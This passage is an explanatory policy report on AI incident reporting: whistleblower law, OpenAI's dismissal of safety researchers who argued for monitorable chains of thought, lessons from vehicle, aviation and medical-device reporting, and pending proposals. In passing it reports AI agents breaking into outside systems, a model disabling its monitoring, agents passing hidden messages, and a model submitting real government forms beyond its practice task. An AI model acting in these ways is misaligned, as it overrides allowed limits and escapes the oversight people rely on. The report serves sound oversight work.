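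Reporting internally first also warns the people who may have caused the problem. They can prepare an explanation, and SB 53 has no rule on preserving evidence. An anonymous reporter may soon be identified, because only a few people may have worked on the system. The company can also decline to act, as OpenAI's executives seem to have done when the two employees warned them about monitoring.

When the concern is a technical danger that managers have no reason to hide, it is usually better to start with the internal channel, because the company can fix the problem fastest. But the engineer in San Francisco had a manager who closed her first ticket, and she heard other managers agree to misdescribe what happened that weekend. She would do better to go to the Attorney General before filing internally, or to do both on the same day, so that the company has little time to tidy its records before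 the state can ask for them.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026, OpenAI investigated contacts between its safety staff and an outsider. Around 1 October it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article syndicated in Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account.

All three had worked on keeping models' reasoning visible. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read this text, called a chain of thought, for signs of trouble. Investigators had used it to study the Hugging Face attack. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper, co-written with Wang and others, arguing that developers should preserve the ability to monitor models this way. By the summer of 2026, people at several labs were discussing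 new designs that could reason for longer while writing down less.

Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking companies not to adopt such designs. Balesni helped write a similar proposal within OpenAI and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says he got permission to speak to Greenblatt and then shared a version without company secrets with him. Korbak was in contact with Greenblatt because OpenAI had put Korbak on the team that worked with METR on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs.

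On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks, OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security staff named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

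In its first public statement, OpenAI said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and alleged a pattern of misconduct (CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026)). The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what information they were accused of mishandling. The table lists the reasons they say they heard, drawn from the Hindustan Times, Financial Express and Koch's *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), an opinion piece critical of OpenAI.

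| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by their account | Their response or other relevant facts |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | A breach of trust, because he dealt with a third party through unsanctioned channels | His work with METR involved contact with Greenblatt; he used both OpenAI's Slack and Signal |
| Balesni | A loss of trust, because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He says he told his managers what he was doing and removed sensitive details |
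| Wang | Repeated access to an executive's email | She says she had asked IT to remove her access, opened one sensitive email by mistake and told the executive at once |

OpenAI has since said it had no problem with Wang's access itself, which leaves its reason for dismissing her unclear. It has also said that staff did not have approval to use Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. The researchers and Greenblatt all deny being The Information's source.

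### The letter and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October the three published a letter they had sent to members of OpenAI's board and its safety committees. They wrote that they had acted within the company's working norms and that the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve the ability to monitor its models and to let its researchers keep talking to others in the field. They also wanted clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups.

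OpenAI replied the next day that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described, but did not say what the breach was. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns (CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026)). It agreed with the letter that monitoring should be preserved and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

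Some of the evidence supports OpenAI. The leak investigation had an obvious cause unrelated to the researchers' advocacy. OpenAI had also tolerated a good deal of public criticism from them. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, but very happy that it let him say so. An employer may also have legal and practical reasons not to publish what it knows about former staff.

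The researchers can point to the timing of their dismissals, which came soon after they had challenged the company on METR's access and on model design. They can also point out that the company's reasons differ from person to person, and that it seems to have partly withdrawn one of them. Outsiders also see a precedent in OpenAI's April 2024 dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner, another researcher, over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers (The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*), and that OpenAI had really dismissed him for taking security concerns to the board.

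The public evidence doesn't settle whether safety advocacy contributed to the dismissals. OpenAI has not said what information it thinks the researchers passed on, or whether it has found The Information's source. Deleting the messages removed evidence that might have shown whether the chats were innocent.

The effect on other staff doesn't depend on the company's motive. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. An employee who can't tell which conversation led to the three losing their jobs will probably avoid all similar ones, including some that OpenAI would have welcomed. The phone checks are also worrying, because if an employee had written to the Attorney General from her own phone, an investigation into something else could have exposed that report.

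The 20 House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three dismissed researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed others who raised safety concerns, and asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They requested answers by 13 November but couldn't compel them with a letter. Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, but his two claims concern the danger from its testing and what it told the public, so the court won't have to decide why OpenAI dismissed the researchers.

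### Whether the law protects talking to outside safety groups

Whistleblower law would probably not have protected Korbak and Balesni's conversations with Greenblatt about safety, even if those conversations were why they lost their jobs. Charlie Bullock of LawAI said that California law generally protects disclosures to the government, to law enforcement or within the company. He knew of no law covering disclosures to outside safety organisations and said there probably shouldn't be one, though he did not conclude from this that the dismissals were right (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*).

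The researchers might have a better claim based on what they said inside the company. SB 53 also covers warnings that a covered employee gives to someone with authority over them. Balesni took his warning about unreadable models to senior people, and Korbak objected internally that METR might not get enough access. The researchers would have to show that these warnings were specific enough to qualify and contributed to the dismissals. OpenAI would cite its investigation's findings in response.

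The law therefore treats recipients differently, in a way that can seem odd. A covered employee might believe that a new design would let a model plan a catastrophe undetected. She could describe the design to the Attorney General, who may have nobody able to assess it, but her employer could dismiss her for describing it to a researcher who had spent years on the problem.

Officials must follow rules for handling the secrets they receive, and state agencies don't compete with labs or go on to work for them. Outside safety groups vary much more. Some have contracts and careful procedures, while others are small and informal, so a law that protected disclosures to any "safety organisation" would have to define the term. Model designs are also among the most valuable things a lab owns.

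The objection is weaker for evaluators that the lab has invited in, because the lab chose them and can bind them to confidentiality. Anthropic has set a clearer rule for this case. In October it announced that METR staff would get "employee-like access" to its systems, and that its employees should share information with them except in certain categories, including model architectures. But the rule excludes the subject that worried the three researchers most, so an Anthropic employee with the same concern could not take the details to METR either.

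On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove findings because they are unfavourable. thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

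Apollo also can't publish information based on its conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Some limit of this kind is reasonable, since an employee may be wrong about what she saw. But this one gives OpenAI influence over evidence that only its staff can supply, and Wang worries that staff will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on" (The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it can't publish what the employee said, so she would have to take that to an authority herself.

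## What the record of incident reporting shows in AI and other industries

The reporting laws for AI labs are too new to show whether reports change anything. Car companies, flight crews and makers of medical devices have been reporting problems to American authorities for much longer. Those authorities receive many reports, but the reports have often been incomplete. Volunteers have also built public collections of AI incidents, mostly from press coverage.

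| Record | Who reports | What reporters gain or risk | How many reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal order on automated-vehicle crashes | 106 named companies, by duty | Daily fines for late, incomplete or false reports | About 9,600 a year (official estimate) |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, by choice | Confidentiality and limited immunity | Roughly 100,000 a year |
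| Medical-device reporting | Manufacturers and hospitals, by duty; doctors and patients, by choice | Penalties for companies and hospitals that don't report | More than 2 million a year |
| AI Incident Database | Volunteers | No legal protection and no penalty | 1,200 incidents in total by October 2025 |

### Crashes of automated vehicles

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The order covers self-driving cars and cars with driver assistance that steers and controls speed while a human stays responsible. Under the older rules, carmakers reported a death only if someone claimed that a defect had caused it, and they filed reports only every three months.

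NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) contains the current rules. A company has five days to report a crash if the system was on in the 30 seconds before it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, struck a pedestrian or cyclist, or set off an air bag. Operators of self-driving cars must also report many minor crashes every month. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a fine of $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

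The deadline starts when the company receives information about a crash from any source, even an unverified news story. Under a rule like this, OpenAI could not have spent four weeks checking facts about the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal before its deadline started. NHTSA also publishes most of each report, because police records already make much of the information public. Companies can ask it to withhold only three items: the version of the driving system, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash.

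NHTSA estimated in *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) that it would receive 9,574 reports a year, or about 26 a day, and that each would take a company two hours to prepare. It has narrowed the order as it learned which reports its investigators used. In 2025 it extended the deadline for reporting the worst crashes from one day to five, because it found that its staff often didn't follow up for several days and that companies tended to contact the agency directly about especially notable crashes. It also stopped asking several companies to report the same crash, because duplicates added little and sometimes caused confusion.

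In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA declined to add near misses to its reporting requirements, saying this would increase the burden on companies. It also wrote that reports on driver assistance had "informed numerous NHTSA investigations". That is the agency's judgement of its own programme, and it doesn't show how many defects NHTSA would have missed without the reports.

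The figures are also a poor guide to which cars are safest. As NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains, companies don't have to report how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars drive. A carmaker whose cars transmit crash data automatically may also report more crashes than a rival that hears of a crash only when an owner calls. Similarly, an AI lab that searches its logs thoroughly will have more incidents to report than one that doesn't.

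### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It had not detected that she was underneath, so it then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise employees spoke to NHTSA by video call the next morning. They didn't mention the dragging, and a technical fault kept that part of their video from playing, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. Cruise's written report that afternoon also left out the dragging, although the form asked what happened after the crash. Yet NHTSA's *Consent Order* records that Cruise had sent the agency the full video before filing the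 report. A second report, on 11 October, also omitted the dragging. Cruise first described it in a report on 3 November.

NHTSA said it discovered the omission by watching the video it had requested from Cruise (SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024)). If the agency had relied on the written reports, it could have taken a month longer to learn about the most serious part of the crash.

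Cruise paid NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million and accepted at least two years of extra oversight. The consent order contains no explanation of the amount. At the 2025 daily penalty rate, penalties for two incomplete reports left uncorrected for 31 and 23 days would total almost exactly that much. Cruise also reviewed its earlier reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

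Federal prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record to influence an investigation. The company admitted this and paid a $500,000 fine under a three-year agreement that lets prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms. California's utilities commission fined Cruise another $112,500, according to EVMagz's *NHTSA Fines General Motors’ Cruise $1.5 Million for Crash Reporting Violations*.

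Cruise's three fines came to about $2.1 million, but losing its licence probably hurt the company far more. Newsday reported that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) revoked Cruise's licence to carry passengers without a driver. Cruise then suspended driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software.

The reporting order was only partly responsible for this. The crash happened on a busy street, so the authorities would have heard about it anyway. But the order required Cruise to give a full written account, which made the omission punishable. If an AI lab left the worst part of an incident out of a report to Cal OES, the evidence would be in the lab's logs, which Cal OES has no power to demand.

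### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a voluntary reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which doesn't regulate pilots or airlines, took over receiving and analysing the reports. The FAA still pays for the programme, now called the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

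A pilot who misreads an instruction and climbs to the wrong altitude can send NASA a description of what happened, and an analyst may phone her with questions. NASA removes her name and other identifying details before it shares the report or adds it to a public database. The FAA can't use her report as evidence against her unless it concerns an accident or a crime.

A pilot who reports a mistake also gets limited immunity if the FAA learns of it in some other way. The agency can still record a violation, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if she acted unintentionally, sent her report within ten days and has had no violation in the previous five years.

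Many of the reports NASA receives describe near misses and small errors that nobody outside the aircraft or control room might otherwise have heard about. When its analysts see a hazard, such as a confusing chart or a runway sign that crews keep misreading, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it, but it can't order anyone to act. The reports also can't show how common an error is, because people choose whether to send them. For example, a pilot has more reason to report a mistake if she knows a controller saw it.

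### Missing reports on medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally gives manufacturers 30 days to report that a medical device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if it would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. A mandatory system can therefore cover near misses, although NHTSA chose not to include them.

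The FDA receives a huge number of reports on medical devices, but in 1986 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the agency. Serious problems were less likely to be reported than minor ones. Manufacturers had a duty to report, but hospitals, where staff saw the failures, did not. In a follow-up study in 1989, the auditors still found serious shortcomings. In 1990 Congress required hospitals to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer.

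That closed a gap in the law, but reports still depend on people recognising an incident when they see one. When a very sick patient dies, a nurse may not suspect the infusion pump. Busy hospitals also gain little from reporting.

The FDA's database is public, but for about two decades the agency let some manufacturers report familiar problems to it in summaries that the public couldn't see. A surgeon who looked up a surgical stapler might have found only a fraction of its known malfunctions, and so might not have known to choose another device. The FDA ended the programme in 2019, after press coverage, and released the old data.

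### Collections built from press reports

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor record harm from many kinds of AI, including chatbots, self-driving cars and deepfakes. The public can search both, but not the confidential reports that labs send to Cal OES. But both depend on what journalists discover and think worth covering, so they would be very unlikely to include a case where a model disabled its monitoring inside a lab.

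In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a collection can show if a type of harm is becoming more common. They borrowed their approach from public health, where officials judge the state of an epidemic from incomplete case counts. They defined six phases for a type of AI incident, including "no evidenced occurrence", "rapid expansion" and "rare and mitigated". Their method corrects the counts for late reports, compares them with how widely people use the technology, and accounts for swings in media attention. Statistical rules then assign each month to a phase.

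Self-driving cars were a good test because California's DMV has much better data on them. Companies that test these cars in the state must report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the AI Incident Database never recorded more than four self-driving incidents in a month, while the DMV recorded up to 22. The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 would mean they moved perfectly together. The phases assigned from the two sources matched in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

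Abraham and colleagues count 85 months in a 74-month period, so their exact percentages may be wrong. Even so, the press-based data contained almost no information about the pattern in the official data.

Between late 2020 and late 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat. The rate per million miles appeared to fall, but the decline was small enough that it could have been chance. Without the mileage figures, nobody could tell whether a rise in incidents meant that the cars had become more dangerous or only that there were more of them.

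Abraham and colleagues argue that experts who read the reports can do better than the statistical rules. Using only the database, they identified three turning points in California: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022, and Cruise's exit in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. This is weak evidence for their method, because they already knew the history and had seen the DMV data. A fairer test would give the database to experts unfamiliar with both.

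They also applied the method to 296 deepfake incidents and found a lasting rise from March 2022. No official count exists to check this against. They estimated how widely people used deepfake software from the number of users who had bookmarked it on GitHub, a code-sharing site, which is a rough measure at best.

The collections can influence public debate even when their evidence is thin. In 2026, the AI Incident Database published a blog post calling deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian ran an article with "study finds" in its headline. Abraham and colleagues, one of whom founded the database, took this to show how much the public wants such judgements and how carefully experts should make them.

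### Which lessons apply to AI labs

Confidential reporting works in aviation partly because there are so many pilots, whereas reports from a handful of AI labs would be hard to anonymise. There would also be too few reports for statistics to reveal much, but an authority could read each one carefully. The 80 or so losses of control that OpenAI allegedly admitted to would be less than 1% of the reports NHTSA expects in a year. Even if each took 200 hours to write up, a hundred times as long as a crash report, the total would be 16,000 hours, less than the 19,200 or so that NHTSA expects car companies to spend each year complying with its reporting order.

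Reports are also easier to act on when few companies are involved. Abraham and colleagues point out that Uber suspended all its self-driving operations immediately after a fatal crash in 2018, whereas nobody could recall deepfake software that thousands of people had already copied. A lab can similarly switch off a model it keeps on its own servers, but not once it has published the model's weights.

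The Cruise case also depended on agencies that already had strong powers. Bommasani and colleagues expected existing regulators to be able to address some of the risks that incident reports uncover, and California could do this with Cruise because it could take away the company's licence. Frontier labs don't need a licence to train models, so even a very alarming report might lead only to a fine or a lawsuit.

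New kinds of failure are harder to define than crashes. NHTSA defines a crash by physical impact, partly so that companies don't have to make subjective decisions about what to report. The FDA's rule on malfunctions relies more on judgement, but a manufacturer can usually predict what would happen if an insulin pump failed again. In May 2026, OpenAI's staff could not have predicted what would happen if agents again left each other messages in a software store. The list of observable events that LawAI favours would follow NHTSA's approach. Labs would also need a way to describe events that aren't on the list, and an authority would need experts who could ask questions, as NASA's analysts do.

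Such a list would soon need changes. NHTSA has revised its order three times since 2021 without new legislation from Congress, but California can change SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident only by passing a new law.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle with labs than with carmakers, because the public can get facts about car crashes from the police but can't do the same for AI incidents. An authority could still publish the date, the developer and the type of event while keeping the technical account confidential. It could also warn other labs about the technical hazard, as NASA does for pilots.

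Limited immunity would be much harder to copy. It works for pilots because the FAA controls the punishment they fear. A lab engineer is more likely to fear her employer, and no agency can promise she will keep her job. The lab may fear bad press and lawsuits under other laws. SB 53 doesn't penalise a company just for having an incident, so Cal OES has little to offer in return for candid reports.

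Lab staff might tell a body with no power to punish labs things they would never tell the Attorney General. After the dismissals at OpenAI, some employees may prefer to describe a near miss to someone who only wants to understand it. But like NASA, that body couldn't make anyone fix a problem, so it would have to work alongside a regulator that could demand evidence.

The hardest difference to overcome is that outsiders may never see any harm from an incident inside an AI lab. Cruise's crash left an injured woman on a public street. Hospital staff saw devices fail, and the FDA still heard about very few cases. A near miss in a cockpit is the closest parallel, since only the people involved may know about it. Pilots report many of these because they can do so at little risk to themselves, but an engineer who reports a near miss from inside a lab risks much more.

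An authority could make up for some of this by asking labs for the records they already keep of how often they run their agents, as well as for individual reports. Eighty losses of control would be alarming in a thousand runs, but could be a very low rate in a billion. The authority would also need to know how many of those runs the lab had searched for problems. It could then read a sample of the raw logs itself and compare them with the lab's reports, as NHTSA did with Cruise's video.

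## Proposals to change the reporting duties

By early December 2026, none of the main proposals to change the reporting duties had become law. Officials in California want developers to report more kinds of incidents, and to report them within 48 hours. In Congress, the main argument is over whether a federal duty should replace the state duties or set a minimum that states can exceed.

### California's recommendations

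Governor Newsom's order of 18 September gave two state agencies, the Government Operations Agency and Cal OES, until 16 November to recommend changes to SB 53. According to CalMatters, he wanted companies to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including break-ins like those of the summer. The law currently requires companies to report a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured.

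The agencies finished their report on time. It recommends wider reporting and shortening the deadline for critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. With 15 days to report, OpenAI could have waited until after the attack on Hugging Face to disclose the takeover of its software store that staff found on 5 July. A 48-hour deadline would have required a report by 7 July, four days before the attack began, if the definition of loss of control covered a takeover inside the company. Legislators still have to write that definition.

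An early report also helps only if someone can act on it. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the recommendations would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a model if officials had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The developer could challenge the order in court. After each order, Cal OES would have to investigate and update its safety guidance.

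California's plan would partly address a problem raised by the research organisation GovAI. Its paper *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* argues that present rules don't reliably lead to independent investigations. For example, OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face attack, but EU law didn't require an outside investigation. California's plan ties the investigation to a shutdown order, though, so an incident that ended before anyone reported it might not be investigated independently.

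The plan would also give the state a source of information besides the company. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) calls for independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. The testers would give regulators their unredacted findings, which could include incidents the company had missed or decided not to report. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. The state may therefore assign auditors instead of letting companies hire them. The recommendations would also extend whistleblower protection to former employees and to contractors, whom legislators removed from SB 53 in 2025.

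These proposals are not binding until the Legislature acts. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

In a Carnegie report published on 10 November, Ziosi and colleagues give a reason not to wait. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may entrench bad policy, while late ones may leave people unprotected. SB 53 is supposed to ease this by producing evidence for later laws, and they say California will need to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. The law's current definition of an incident does this badly, since it may not have covered any of the roughly 80 losses of control that Attorney General Bonta attributes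 to OpenAI.

### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it became the first major lab to ask for changes to it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wants the law to cover models in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI would limit these incidents to conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

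The monitoring duty is the most useful part because it would reduce the advantage that current deadlines give companies that don't look for incidents. The word "could" suggests that some near misses would count.

But the definition leaves out most of what happens inside a lab. A model that disabled its developer's monitoring would not qualify, because no third party is involved. Some incidents outside the lab would not qualify either. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) described a case that Anthropic disclosed in October. The company had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. The model apparently bypassed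 no security controls and took no confidential information, so OpenAI's definition would not cover the case, though a duty to report loss of control might.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would create a federal duty to report safety incidents. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. It would cover developers that train models above the same computing threshold as SB 53. They would have to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept reviews by independent organisations, according to Saxena.

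As introduced, section 9(b) of the bill would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters, although the word "new" might suggest that existing state laws would survive.

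Trahan has since changed her position. On 19 November she released a summary of a rewritten bill with "floor preemption", under which Congress would set a minimum and states could keep stricter laws. Lau and colleagues say it would also require reports on more incidents. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him. In September he hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December on a combined AI package.

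Utah's HB 286 would have made large developers report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. It died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back. If the bill became law, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would probably void its reporting duty, while Trahan's version would leave the duty in place provided it was stricter than the federal one.

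However, it can be hard to say which of two reporting duties is stricter. New York's deadline is shorter than California's but starts later, so a company that investigates for a month before deciding could report later under New York's rule. If Congress adopts a floor, it will need to specify whether courts should compare whole laws or each part separately.

The computing threshold also limits the reporting duties. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that open models and AI agents urgently need independent incident reporting too. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that copies itself from device to device. The developer of such a model may never learn of an attack, because the model runs on other people's computers. A wider duty would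 therefore have to fall partly on the people and companies that run agents.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Under the bill, developers would report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. The draft would override state and local rules on incident reports, public risk disclosures and outside audits.

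It would also require evaluators themselves to report their findings to the department within 72 hours if they found an imminent danger of the kinds the bill lists. This would help when a company disagreed with its evaluator about a danger. But the draft requires harm on the same scale as SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so most of the incidents of 2026 would probably not have triggered the duty. Companies could also pay their evaluators directly, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

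Critics objected most to the limits on government power. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before it could halt a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that this might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act in some important ways. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quoted Bullock but disagreed, and doubted that the draft was better than no new law.

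The draft also seemed to conflict with Anthropic's June statement that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* called this a contradiction. It is one only if the draft falls short of a strong law, and the critics and the company disagree about whether it does.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered critics of the company's draft bill in a statement that thezvi quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said any preemption of state law should be narrow, and that the draft left states free to pass whistleblower laws and protect children. He promised to revise it so that states clearly kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model.

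The promised changes don't include incident reporting. Cimino said a common federal standard makes sense there, so the revised draft would probably still end the duty to report to Cal OES. A California engineer might then keep her state whistleblower protection while the company report she wanted to compare with her own account went to the federal government.

### Voluntary reports to the federal government

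Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Secure AI Development Act on 21 July. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the bill would set up a framework for testing frontier models before release and a voluntary system for reporting safety incidents. The House's version of the annual defence bill, which passed 216 to 212, would create a separate programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon. That programme would not cover a lab's internal tests in general.

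The White House has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an accord on advanced AI. According to the Associated Press and other coverage, the accord is not legally enforceable and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of these commitments is a duty to report incidents to the government, though an auditor or a board may learn about them.

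Separately, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, according to Hoefer. It then put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process. Three federal agencies also published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

Congress has not passed a law letting the task force fine a company for failing to report. The demand could still have some effect, because the administration can press companies in other ways. It banned Anthropic from Pentagon contracts in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for almost three weeks in June, as Yeni Şafak noted. But a company that reports out of fear of losing a contract can't know in advance what it must report or what will happen if it reports.

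The table compares the proposals as of early December 2026, with present California law first.

| Proposal | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 today | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Cal OES | Up to $1 million per violation | Gives way where federal law overrides it |
| California's recommendations | More incidents; Newsom asked for loss of control | 48 hours | Government agencies | SB 53's, unless legislators change it | Would strengthen SB 53 |
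| OpenAI's request | Conduct that could breach a third party's security and expose its confidential information | SB 53's, unless legislators change it | Cal OES, under SB 53 | SB 53's, unless legislators change it | Would widen SB 53 |
| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's rewrite | More safety incidents than in the July bill | Full text unreleased | Full text unreleased | Full text unreleased | Displaces only weaker state laws; the July bill would bar state reporting duties |
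| Secure AI Development Act | Incidents that companies choose to report | Voluntary | A federal reporting system | None for choosing not to report | A voluntary system doesn't by itself replace a state duty |
| Anthropic's draft | Critical safety incident; for evaluators, an imminent danger | 72 hours for evaluators' findings | Commerce Department | Weaker enforcement than the FRONTIER Act, according to thezvi | Overrides state reporting duties |
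| Super Intelligence Force's demand | Incidents involving a developer's models | Immediately | Federal officials | No statutory penalty | None |

### One federal recipient or several states

The technology industry's main argument for a single federal law is cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimated in 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast pointed out that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group expects if companies adopt AI faster. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, so it gives almost no indication of the cost of incident reports.

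That cost is probably small. The three state laws have nearly the same definitions and cover only a few companies. Most of the work is investigating the incident, which a company has to do only once. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, has warned that inconsistent state rules could drive smaller businesses out of some states. That argument may be valid for other AI laws, but it hardly applies to companies that can afford to train a frontier model.

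Reporting could take more work if many more states adopted duties with different definitions. An engineer might then spend the first two days after a break-in filling in forms instead of containing it. A common form would avoid much of this extra work, and every recipient would still get a report. States could also accept a federal report in place of a state one, as California, New York and Illinois already allow in principle.

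Expertise is a better argument for sending reports to a federal agency. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has worked with leading developers to evaluate their models. Federal agencies can combine a report with classified intelligence and contact a foreign government quickly, which would have been useful when OpenAI's agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal. Cal OES has only recently begun to hire AI specialists, and it would be wasteful for every state to compete for the same few people. A single office could also notice when several labs had the same failure. Hoefer argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from the same factual record.

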